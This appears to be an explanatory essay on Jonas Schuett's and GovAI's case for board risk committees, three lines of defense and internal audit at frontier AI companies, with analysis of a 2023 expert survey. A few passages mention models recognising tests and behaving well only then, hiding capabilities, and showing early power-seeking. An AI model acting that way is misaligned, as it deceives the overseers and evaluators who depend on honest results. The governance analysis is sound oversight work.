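# Jonas Schuett and GovAI on board-level risk governance at frontier AI companies

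## How would three lines of defense divide responsibility for AI risk?

Risk governance is the part of corporate governance that determines who in a company manages its risks, who checks that work and who reports on it to the board of directors. Much of it comes from banking. Failures of risk management helped to cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and afterwards regulators paid closer attention to whether banks had a board risk committee and a senior executive in charge of risk. They also began to recommend the three lines of defense, a scheme for dividing up risk management work. Since 2022, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett has argued that frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, should adopt the same structures.

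Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund. He leads the risk management team at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), holds a doctorate in law and regularly advises frontier AI companies and governments, according to GovAI's profile *Jonas Freund*. The OECD's older profile, *Jonas Schuett*, also lists a post as AI adviser at the UK Cabinet Office and an internship at Google DeepMind. GovAI began in 2018 inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. Schuett first made his case in December 2022, in the preprint *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). *AI & Society* accepted his revised version (2023) in October 2023 and later included it in a 2025 issue. In May 2023 he released *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), which he revised in 2024 for *Risk Analysis*. That same month, Schuett, Dreksler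 and colleagues released *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of 51 specialists that covered such structures among many other practices.

### The board's information problem

A board of directors sets a company's strategic priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its chief executive. Its non-executive directors, who hold no management post in the company, work part-time and learn most of what they know about the business from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Those executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal–agent problem, in which the board (the principal) is legally responsible for risk oversight, while the executives (its agents) do the work and know far more about it. If the executives of an AI company want to release a model and report that their tests found no dangerous capabilities,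 a part-time director has little means of telling whether the tests were any good.

Schuett proposes giving the board two separate reporting lines. The chief risk officer (CRO), the senior executive responsible for risk management, reports to the board risk committee, a permanent committee of directors that oversees the company's risk management. The CRO tells this committee how large the risks are and what the company has done about them. The chief audit executive (CAE), who heads internal audit, reports to the audit committee, which is made up mainly of non-executive directors. The CAE tells the audit committee how far it can trust what the CRO says. Schuett's example is "their method for evaluating risks is flawed".

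In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a specific team, not just any check a company runs on itself. The team is independent of senior management, assesses whether risk management works, and reports to the board. It provides assurance, which is an independent, evidence-based judgment on whether the controls are adequate and working. Even an honest CRO cannot provide this, because the CRO is part of management and reports to the chief executive as well as to the risk committee.

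### The three lines

In the three lines of defense model, the first line is the people who take risks in their ordinary work and have to manage them. The second line is specialists who help them do this and challenge how they do it. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the first two. External auditors and supervisory authorities outside the company provide further assurance.

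The scheme's origins are unclear, and Schuett mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. By 2003 the UK's Financial Services Authority had noted that many firms used it, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a seller of risk management software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, published the version that became dominant in 2013. The IIA (2020) later renamed it the Three Lines Model, dropping "of Defense" on the ground that decisions about risk are also about seizing opportunities. Schuett uses the 2020 version but keeps the older name. The IIA issued another revision on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps the core structure, so it does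 not make Schuett's adaptation for AI companies out of date.

In that translation, the **first line** consists of the people who build the models and products. The lowest level of responsibility belongs to the manager of a single AI product, or of the AI component inside a larger product, at a large technology company, and to the senior researcher who leads a project at a research lab. Managers of broader product or research areas are above them, and one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer, has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting this ultimate responsibility between executives because that can dilute it.

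The first line does most of the risk management. It identifies risks using taxonomies, incident databases and scenario analyses. It estimates how likely and severe they are, typically using tests of what a model can do and an assessment of the company's safeguards. It then acts on the estimates, for instance by training the model further to behave differently, protecting the model's weights from theft, or letting customers use the model only through a controlled interface. It must also ensure that the company obeys the law and its own ethics principles, and keep the board informed of results.

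The **second line** consists mainly of the legal and compliance team and the risk management team, which is led by the chief risk officer (CRO). These teams write policies and templates, train staff, and provide expertise that product and research managers lack, such as how to interpret the EU's AI Act or run a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to break a system's safeguards. They also monitor whether risk management achieves its objectives, using indicators like the number of incidents or the share of staff trained in a given subject. Which line someone belongs to depends on their responsibilities rather than their department, so lawyers who only write opinions and have no power to decide are in the second line, while those responsible for ensuring compliance are in the first.

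Schuett thinks an AI company should generally not ask its safety researchers and ethicists to do this supporting and challenging. Teams for technical safety, ethics, policy or governance could take on second-line duties, he writes, but in practice they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that uses them anyway would have to prepare them for the wider role, for example with workshops. His sample organization chart puts the head of alignment (research on making models behave as intended) on the research side, under the chief scientific officer, so alignment researchers are in the first line.

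This advice is debatable. Schuett says the second line should be able to explain, among other things, how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and how to make language models more truthful. The safety researchers are likely to be the employees who know most about those subjects. If they stay out of the second line, the CRO has to hire people with comparable expertise or rely on the researchers' own account of their tests.

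The **third line** is internal audit. Its staff can interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, commission external audits, and hire a red team to look for risks their colleagues have missed. They can look for flaws in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Schuett also wants them to examine how well the company has implemented the three lines. An ethics board could share this work if it is independent of management but still part of the organization.

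### Large technology companies and research labs

Schuett wrote for large technology companies, such as Microsoft and Meta, and for medium-sized research labs, in which he included OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He acknowledged that the boundary between the two groups is blurry, since Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet.

A large technology company usually has a risk management team and internal auditors already. They focus on business risks such as lawsuits and reputational damage, and harm to society from AI is seldom a major concern. Schuett would extend the existing risk team's remit to AI rather than create a separate team, because two teams could each leave a problem to the other. He would also form an AI sub-team within internal audit or assign individual auditors to AI. A research lab typically starts with neither function. Schuett suggests that it could create a risk management team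 or give supporting duties to people elsewhere in the company, but it would need a new internal audit team or at least one person with that job.

The minimal version for labs poses a danger if the same person both manages risks and audits how well the company manages them. The IIA's 2026 statement allows a chief audit executive to take on second-line responsibilities if there are safeguards for internal audit's independence. Protecht finds the recommended safeguards sensible but doubts that they resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. The arrangement may be a reasonable start for a lab with a handful of risk staff, but it is much harder to justify at a company with thousands of employees.

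### Why the division might reduce risk

Schuett offers three arguments that the scheme would prevent harm to individuals and society. He warns that, because robust evidence is lacking, the arguments rest on what seems plausible.

Schuett begins with gaps in coverage. A risk may have no owner, which can easily happen with a diffuse harm. Two teams may each believe the other is dealing with it. Or its owner may lack the time, information or expertise to address it. In each case the company can underestimate the total risk of a system and release it without sufficient precautions. Under the three lines, the people closest to a risk are responsible for it and can turn to specialists, while auditors look for whatever both groups have missed.

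Schuett concedes that there seem to be no public data on whether gaps in risk coverage are common enough to matter. He finds it plausible that they contributed to some of the incidents rated "moderate" or "severe" in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. This is weak support, since an incident can have many causes. His reply to the objection that capable people matter more than organization charts is stronger. He says that both are necessary, and even an excellent engineer will not manage a risk that she believes is somebody else's job.

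Dividing responsibility among three lines does not guarantee that they coordinate. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organizations had not started to integrate their assurance work or were in the early stages. Only 9% had a mature effort underway. Integrated assurance is a more demanding standard than having three lines, but the figures suggest that companies often create the functions long before the functions work together.

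Schuett argues that the three lines of defense could also expose practices that look good on paper but fail in use, and he calls this one of the best arguments for the scheme. A company might rely on a single taxonomy to find a wide range of risks, forget that someone could steal an unreleased model, or judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Internal auditors are responsible for finding such flaws and reporting them to the board. Schuett anticipates the reply that companies already take great care when the stakes are high, as before the release of a state-of-the-art model. He would not want to depend on that care, because less obvious cases can slip through and Anthropic had itself described the difficulty of evaluating its models. How much internal audit finds will depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to look.

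Finally, Schuett argues that an independent source of information would help directors make better use of powers they already have, such as replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. He expects the gain to be greater at research labs than at large technology companies, most of which already have internal auditors.

Schuett says very little about the board risk committee itself. The published version places it on the organization chart and has the CRO report to it, but doesn't specify who should sit on it, what expertise they need or what powers they should have. The powers Schuett mentions, over the chief executive and over strategic decisions, belong to the board as a whole. A company could therefore follow the paper closely and still only move the information problem from the full board to a risk committee whose members cannot interpret a test for dangerous capabilities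 and have no say over a release.

Schuett also considers four side benefits: less duplicated work, a better reputation, easier hiring and cheaper financing. He plays most of them down. He even comes close to defending duplicated work, since a company that faces catastrophic risks should prefer too much coverage to a gap.

### Evidence and criticism from other industries

Many companies use the three lines of defense. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organization followed the IIA's version of the model. A study of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, published in 2021, put the share at 88%, and at 96% among financial institutions. Schuett takes these figures to show that most listed companies have adopted the model. The figures probably overstate adoption somewhat, because the 2015 figure leaves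 out respondents who were unfamiliar with the model, and both surveys questioned internal auditors, who almost by definition work at organizations with a third line.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defense help a company reduce its risks to an acceptable level, keep managers and directors aware of them, and comply with the rules on risk. There is research on internal audit alone, and a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that those that adhered more closely to first- and second-line practices also tended to do better financially. Neither shows whether the three lines together make anyone safer. Schuett counts past scandals and crises at companies with three lines as weak evidence against the scheme, though he notes that bad implementation could have caused them. He also sees its lasting popularity as weak evidence that it works, but acknowledges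 that companies may keep it out of habit.

Schuett suggests some reasons why the evidence is missing. Randomized trials of company structure aren't feasible. Firms also implement the scheme in so many ways that they are hard to compare, a point the 2022 preprint credits to the language model GPT-3. Even good studies of banks might not apply to AI companies, because AI companies concentrate on research and their products can do harm in a broader range of settings.

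Most criticism of the three lines model comes from finance. Schuett takes four weaknesses from Arndorfer and Minto's *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015). Companies have tended to reward first-line staff for profit more than for caution. Second-line staff often work too closely with the profit-seekers and can adopt their appetite for risk. They also often lack the skills to challenge what the first line does. The quality of internal audit depends on the individuals who do it. Other critics say that the extra layers are bureaucratic and expensive, and that they create a false sense of security. On the last point, Schuett quotes Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Second-line staff also may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

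Most of this would apply to an AI company with little change. Schuett says in the internal audit paper that the researchers and engineers who test a model have strong incentives to develop and deploy it quickly. The shortage of skills in the second line could be worse than in a bank, because few people can judge a frontier model and Schuett advises leaving safety teams out of that line.

Schuett replies that these shortcomings should be taken seriously but do not discredit the whole scheme, and that practitioners have improved it over time. He thinks companies should ask how to implement it effectively rather than whether it is effective. That is sensible advice for a company that has already decided to adopt it, but it is an inadequate defense of the scheme, because it allows every failure to be blamed on the implementation rather than the design.

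Banks' experience leaves it unclear how well the three lines model works. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a review by the financial-markets industry body FMSB, says that firms have worked on their three lines continuously, but problems kept occurring and people periodically judged the model to be badly designed, badly implemented or both. *The three lines of defence*, published in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks have had to revise the model almost constantly and that placing risk controllers in the first line proved costly. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among those that changed their frameworks. One senior risk manager at a large US bank was more positive, estimating that the model was about 80% of the way to maturity, up from 30% three or four years earlier.

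Schuett's design makes a single executive accountable for the risks of research or product development, and makes the CRO the single point of accountability for the risk management process. This answers the objection that shared responsibility becomes nobody's responsibility more specifically than his general reply does. It should help, as long as the company makes clear which of the two prevails when they disagree about a release. He says less about cost, arguing only that catastrophic risks justify some redundancy.

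Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line, made up of external auditors and supervisory authorities who work closely with internal audit. Schuett is unconvinced, citing the view that more lines would overcomplicate the model and that firms and regulators do not want structural changes. The second objection has little force for an AI company that has yet to build any lines, though it is understandable in a bank that has spent years on three. An AI company also cannot copy external supervision from banking by itself. Bank supervisors can inspect risk managers and auditors and demand changes, but frontier AI companies had no comparable authority over them in 2023.

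## Why would a frontier AI company need internal audit?

In 2023, no outside body supervised frontier AI companies, so their boards had to rely largely on checks that the companies arranged themselves. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that these checks should include a team of internal auditors. Frontier models could cause large-scale harm, and companies will sometimes misjudge the risk. The employees who assess it often want to release the model, so they may overlook mistakes, and nobody else in the company has the job of finding them. Internal auditors could find some of these mistakes and tell the board, and Schuett thinks this benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

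Even if all of this is true, it shows only that internal audit would be useful. Companies might not need it, since somebody else might catch the same mistakes. Despite its title, the first version, Schuett's *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), concludes that labs should "seriously consider" setting up such a team.

### Why mistakes are likely

Schuett lists five challenges: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, released models are hard to keep from causing harm, models spread quickly, their risks are difficult to assess, and their developers do not follow best practices in risk governance. The argument for internal audit depends on the last two. Auditors cannot stop a model from acquiring a capability, or retrieve its weights once someone has published or stolen them, and the first three challenges mostly make a mistaken risk assessment more harmful.

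Many of the risks have no precedent. Any list of them will probably be incomplete, and companies have so little historical data that they have to forecast how likely and how severe the harm would be. In 2024 Schuett also suggested that models might learn to recognize a test and behave well only during it. He thought risk assessment methods in AI were much less sophisticated than those in nuclear power or aviation. His inference that some of the methods AI companies use will be flawed seems sound.

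In 2024, Schuett could find no public evidence that the leading developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, internal audit or the three lines of defense. Some had unusual structures, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors. OpenAI's Preparedness team dealt only with catastrophic risks, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. No team seemed to manage all of a company's risks together, as enterprise risk management (ERM) requires, and none seemed to check whether risk management worked. Schuett acknowledges that companies may have had such structures without disclosing them.

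The argument is somewhat circular, because a company's lack of internal audit is a problem only if internal audit would help, which is what Schuett sets out to show. The stronger point is that nobody seemed to be checking methods that were likely to contain errors.

### What auditors could find

Schuett gives four reasons why a company's tests for dangerous capabilities might mislead it, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

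- The company may never test for some capabilities. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask industry bodies what other developers test for.
- Results in a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from an initial set, which would show decision-makers how much to trust them.
- The people who built the model often run the tests, and they may play down worrying results. Auditors could sit in on the discussions and challenge the interpretation.
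- Most tests record what a model does without revealing why, so a model could hide what it is capable of. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves.

Testing for deception is research that few auditors could do. Their work in other industries is much closer to examining how a team chose its tests and who had an interest in the result.

Auditors could also examine security and compliance with the company's safety framework. The frameworks that Schuett discusses, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, committed the companies to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so those involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could check whether compliance is more than superficial, but only if the scope of their work is broad enough. Microsoft's framework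 mentions independent internal audit, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is unclear whether those auditors test how well the controls on frontier AI risk work or only whether staff follow the procedure.

Schuett would also make internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. She might trust auditors more than other colleagues because they do not answer to management. They also work for the company, so she could show them confidential material without leaking it. The auditors could take the matter to the board and advise her on how to protect herself. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

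### The OpenAI board crisis

Finally, internal audit could tell directors how far to trust management's reports. Schuett thinks this matters more now that boards take part in safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the board to overrule senior management, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Schuett's cautionary example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman soon returned. Only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board (Fortune, 2024). Schuett mentions reports that the directors felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them, but advises readers to treat these with skepticism. He says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed. He concludes only that it can be extremely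 consequential when executives know much more than their board.

More has emerged about the crisis, though much of it is still one side's account. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and found a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman (Fortune, 2024). Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the firing was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). But some of the disputed statements concerned safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

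In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar episode when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati said Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. A jury rejected the suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict does not settle whether her account was right.

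If these accounts are accurate, Schuett's example is more persuasive now than it was in 2024. An auditor with a committee's records and a reason to look at them could check whether it approved three changes or one, even without understanding language models. It is less clear that an audit would have changed how the crisis ended. The directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. Better-informed directors might have failed too, although a written finding from an independent team would have given them evidence to show.

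### A constructed example

In an invented case, a company tests whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release if the model solves at least half of 40 expert tasks. The model solves 14, or 35%, and the research lead recommends release. An engineer points out that the model had only one attempt at each task. When she gives it ten attempts at each, it solves 23, or 57.5%. The research lead replies that ten attempts are unrealistic.

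The **CRO** did not build the model and can look beyond this one test. He finds that the framework does not specify the number of attempts, and he judges that existing safeguards would block most requests for help with an attack. He tells the board risk committee that the model is below the threshold and puts the engineer's result in an appendix. He has said nothing false, but a part-time director could easily miss the dispute.

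The internal auditors read the test logs, interview the engineer and compare the procedure with the one for the previous model. They find that the previous model had ten attempts, and that the team switched to one after seeing early results for the new model. They can establish this without deciding how dangerous the model is. The chief audit executive tells the audit committee that the board should not rely on the 35% figure. The board can now delay the release, order another test by outsiders, require the stronger safeguards, or accept the risk knowing that the result is disputed.

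This could go wrong at almost any point. The engineer might keep quiet, or the auditors might not be scheduled to review these tests until the following year. The auditors might lack the knowledge to question the research lead's explanation. The chief executive might persuade the CAE to describe the change of method as a lapse in documentation. Because the CRO and the CAE report to different committees, each committee might hear only part of what happened and not share it with the other. The directors might also understand the problem and approve the release anyway.

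### Delay, capture and scarce expertise

Schuett admits that researchers and executives may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and that audits could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months more. He replies that such a delay might be in the company's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Bard's mistakes were an embarrassment that a product team should catch, so they tell us little about what a company would gain by repeating a test for dangerous capabilities. The company would bear the cost of that delay, while much of the benefit would go to the public.

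Capture by management is a more serious problem, because it undermines the independence that is supposed to make internal audit valuable. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed chief audit executives in North America, 494 of them according to the Journal of Accountancy. *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) reports that nearly 55% said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. Almost a third had received orders to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody, which gives whistleblowers good reason to worry.

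These answers measure pressure on auditors, not how often they gave in. The question also covered auditors' whole careers. Rittenberg found a lower share, 23%, in a worldwide survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals, and another 11% declined to answer. Still, pressure on auditors is clearly common.

Formal independence and a regulator's supervision did not prevent internal audit from failing at Wells Fargo, a large, heavily regulated bank. Thousands of its employees engaged in sales misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable targets. The OCC (2025), a US bank regulator, concluded that between 2013 and 2016 the chief auditor and an audit director failed to plan audits that would detect and document the misconduct, and failed to escalate it adequately. It also concluded that the audit director failed to stay independent of the bank's largest business line. In April 2025, the OCC announced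 that both had settled, with penalties of $100,000 and $50,000.

Finally, few people know both frontier AI and auditing. A company could train experienced auditors in AI, but Schuett worries that people used to lawsuits and bad publicity might be insensitive to much larger stakes. It could instead train AI governance experts in auditing, but they might learn too slowly or misjudge what is politically feasible inside a company. He suggests a mix of both. He doubts that any candidate meets all the requirements for head of the team, and he has no recommendation for solving this. In 2024 Schuett also noted that no methodology for the internal audit of frontier AI existed, and that one could quickly become outdated.

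### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have linked internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. The most relevant study is *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (2020), by Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues. They compared audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company. The heads of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk and greater improvement in performance.

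Comparing units within one company is a good design because it rules out explanations that apply to the whole company or period. But the study measured what managers believed about their own units, and a manager who has just spent weeks with auditors may well believe that things have improved. A business manager's sense of risk is also a poor guide to whether an AI model might help someone build a weapon. The study modestly supports the idea that internal audit reduces ordinary business risks, but offers very little support for the claim that it would prevent a catastrophe. Carcello and colleagues also found larger reductions in risk at companies whose audit function had undergone a quality review, which fits Schuett's advice to have outsiders review the auditors every two or three years.

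Schuett conceded in 2023 that the findings from other industries do not match the benefits he claims, and that these benefits "remain somewhat speculative". The 2024 version no longer lists the lack of evidence as a main limitation, but he still calls for empirical research once a developer has set up an internal audit function.

### External audit and combined assurance

Schuett would counter capture by adding people over whom management has less influence, including external auditors and independent red teams. He sees external audit as a complement to internal audit. External auditors are more independent, but they typically examine a company at one point in time, and an AI company may be reluctant to show them ongoing research. Internal auditors are there all year, see more, and get to know the company's norms and culture.

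A board that hears from several groups may receive too many reports and still miss something. Someone who read the safety framework might tell the board that it is sound, and the board might never learn that the company has not put parts of it into practice. In combined assurance, a company coordinates everyone who gives the board assurance, usually with internal audit in the lead. Schuett wants these groups to use the same terms, risk categories and thresholds, share their test methods and results, and submit joint reports where appropriate. He acknowledged in 2024 that there was not much to coordinate yet, since outside checks were mainly red teaming and model evaluations. Many companies in other industries have also found combined assurance hard to implement.

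Schuett does not discuss the risk that a CAE captured by management could soften the external auditors' findings when coordinating a joint report. External auditors should therefore be able to go to the board directly, even if that gives directors more to read.

### How to set it up

The 2023 version of the paper includes a blueprint for an internal audit team, but the 2024 version leaves the practical details to future research. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address four of the open questions in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They draw on professional standards and examples from elsewhere, so their answers are informed but untested proposals.

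Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release, and produces findings that go out of date fastest. Auditing the systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights, uses established IT methods. It can show whether the company would notice a user bypassing its safeguards, but not how often users succeed. Auditing decisions is cheapest because it relies mainly on interviews and documents, but a company can have excellent procedures and poor controls. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Gomez and colleagues would choose the mix of audits based on the company's most serious risks.

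A company can staff internal audit with its own employees or hire an outside firm. An in-house team knows the company and keeps sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Auditors recruited from a safety team may also end up reviewing controls they helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, although this takes more coordination.

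A company still needs some in-house capacity, and Schuett's suggested starting team of a CAE and two auditors looks small. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allots 280 days to three audits. If these are person-days, two auditors who each work 220 days a year would spend nearly two-thirds of their time on those audits.

Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three releases. More frequent audits take up more of the time of the safety staff and engineers being audited. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for stable areas such as board oversight, more frequent ones for fast-changing risks, and automated monitoring of technical controls. When something unexpected happens, they propose a rapid review of six to eight weeks, which gives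 the board only limited assurance. Even a rapid review would last roughly a third to a half of the time between releases.

Professional standards call for auditors to have unrestricted access, but each person with access to a model's weights adds a possible route for theft. If auditors see only policies and procedures, they can judge whether the controls are well designed but not whether they work. Gomez and colleagues propose giving general auditors access to governance documents, while technical specialists inspect the most sensitive material in a secure environment from which they cannot export data. Access can also be brief and limited in volume, as it was when OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the hidden reasoning of two of its models. Auditors who still cannot see enough should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

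Gomez and colleagues note that a company could let only the chief audit executive (CAE) see its most sensitive material, and have outside specialists rely on the CAE's answers. That would protect the model's weights, but the outsiders could not check the person management has the most reason to pressure.

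## Did experts support these structures in the 2023 survey?

Most did, at least in principle. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked specialists what "AGI labs" should do to reduce risk. They used this term for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. About four in five of those who answered wanted labs to have a board risk committee, and slightly more wanted internal audit. Support for testing models before release was much stronger. The survey did not require respondents to say what they would give up for any of these measures.

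### How the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and received 51 responses (55.4%) between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional, and each optional statement received between 36 and 39 answers. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement.

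Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia, 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, and none in government. Lab staff made up 49% of respondents. The paper's figure of 43.9% is their share of all sector selections, since some people selected more than one sector. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 were from Google DeepMind, one was from Anthropic and none was from OpenAI. The others named included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and Robert Trager of GovAI itself.

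The authors chose respondents for their expertise in AI safety and governance. They acknowledge that they probably favored experts they already knew, and that future surveys should include people from organization studies and from industries like aviation and nuclear power. This selection matters more for the statement about a board risk committee than for most of the others, because the respondents knew a great deal about the dangers of AI, but there is less reason to think they knew what makes a board committee effective. None of the 33 named respondents listed an affiliation with a bank, an audit firm or a professional body for auditors.

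### Support for each structure

Thirty-seven people responded to the optional statement that labs should have a board risk committee, "a permanent committee within the board of directors". Of these, 30 (81.1%) agreed, 20 of them strongly and 10 somewhat. One was neutral, two strongly disagreed and four did not know. Excluding those who did not know, the mean rating was 1.39 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), which placed the committee 26th of the 50 practices.

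Fourteen respondents skipped the statement. Even if all of them had opposed a committee, 30 of 51 (59%) would still have been in favor.

The table compares the committee with related practices and with the highest-rated practice in the survey, a risk assessment before deployment. In a third-party governance audit, outsiders examine how a company makes decisions.

| Practice | Answers | Agreed | Did not know | Agreed, leaving out "don't know" | Mean | Rank by mean |
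|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 51 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 1.90 | 1 |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 90.9% | 1.39 | 26 |
| Chief risk officer (CRO) | 38 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 88.2% | 1.38 | 27 |
| Third-party governance audits | 37 | 86.5% | 5.4% | 91.4% | 1.34 | 31 |
| Internal audit | 51 | 86.3% | 0.0% | 86.3% | 1.29 | 36 |
| Enterprise risk management (ERM) | 51 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 76.3% | 1.00 | 44 |

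Internal audit has a higher agreement rate than the committee but a lower mean, mainly because the agreement rate counts "don't know" answers as not agreeing. Four people gave that answer about the committee and nobody did about internal audit. If those answers are excluded, the committee is ahead on both measures. The committee's supporters were also more likely to agree strongly (two-thirds, compared with 59% for internal audit). I would not read much into the difference, since a single respondent accounts for almost three percentage points in the committee's results.

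Support for these structures was not especially strong by the survey's own standards. The committee's mean score equals the average for all 50 practices, and its agreement rate is slightly below the average of 85.2%. In GovAI's announcement, *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported "overwhelming support" for many practices, but their five examples all involve assessing, testing or restricting models.

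Enterprise risk management (ERM) received the least support of the risk governance practices, and a quarter of respondents had no view on it. Schuett and colleagues attribute this to their wording, which gave two frameworks as examples without explaining the idea. They are probably right, but ERM is close to the core of a chief risk officer's job, so some respondents who wanted labs to appoint one may have had only a rough idea of what that person would do.

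### Lab staff and other respondents

Lab staff gave the board committee a higher mean rating than other respondents did (1.61 against 1.08) but rated internal audit lower (1.12 against 1.55). The samples are too small to conclude that people at labs are happy to have a board committee but don't want auditors examining their work. Only 18 lab staff and 12 others rated the committee, while 25 lab staff and 22 others rated internal audit. There was no significant difference between sectors on any individual statement.

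Five people account for most of both gaps. The published totals, means and standard errors fit only one breakdown of the committee ratings, in which all 18 lab staff agreed and both strong disagreements came from the 12 others. Without those two people, the others would average 1.70, higher than the lab staff's average. The same arithmetic shows that all three people who disagreed with internal audit worked at labs. Without them, lab staff would average 1.45, close to the others' 1.55.

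Schuett and colleagues found a significant difference between sectors across the 50 statements taken together. They report mean ratings of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. This result looks shaky. They used a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic counts pairs with one member from each group. Twenty-five lab staff and 13 academics form only 325 pairs, but the reported statistic is 325,295, so they must have treated each rating as if it came from a different person. That exaggerates the certainty, because someone who likes one safety practice tends to like others. The paper's statement-by-statement figures also average about 1.42 for lab staff and 1.45 for academics. The mismatch may come from how Schuett and colleagues classified people who ticked two sectors.

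### What respondents added

Respondents also suggested 50 practices that were missing from the list. One was that labs should use the three lines of defense. Another was that labs should have an independent board with technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put benefits to society above profit. This goes further than the statement on the committee, which doesn't specify who would sit on it or whose interests they would serve. A third was that labs should have controls to stop any one person or group from deploying a system after the company's own governance process had found it potentially harmful or illegal. Each of these ideas came from a single respondent, so the survey doesn't show how many others shared it.

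On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, 21 invitees joined the seven authors for an online workshop on how to create best practices. They discussed obstacles including competitive pressure, antitrust law, the lack of agreed criteria for evaluating models, and liability, since a lab that documents a risk may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. This is a problem for risk officers and internal auditors, whose jobs include documenting risks. Participants also stressed enforcement, and suggested that a third party could check whether labs follow best practices.

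The authors used the workshop to remind people to complete the survey, so some respondents may have answered after hearing the discussion. It is unclear how much difference this made.

### How much does the agreement mean?

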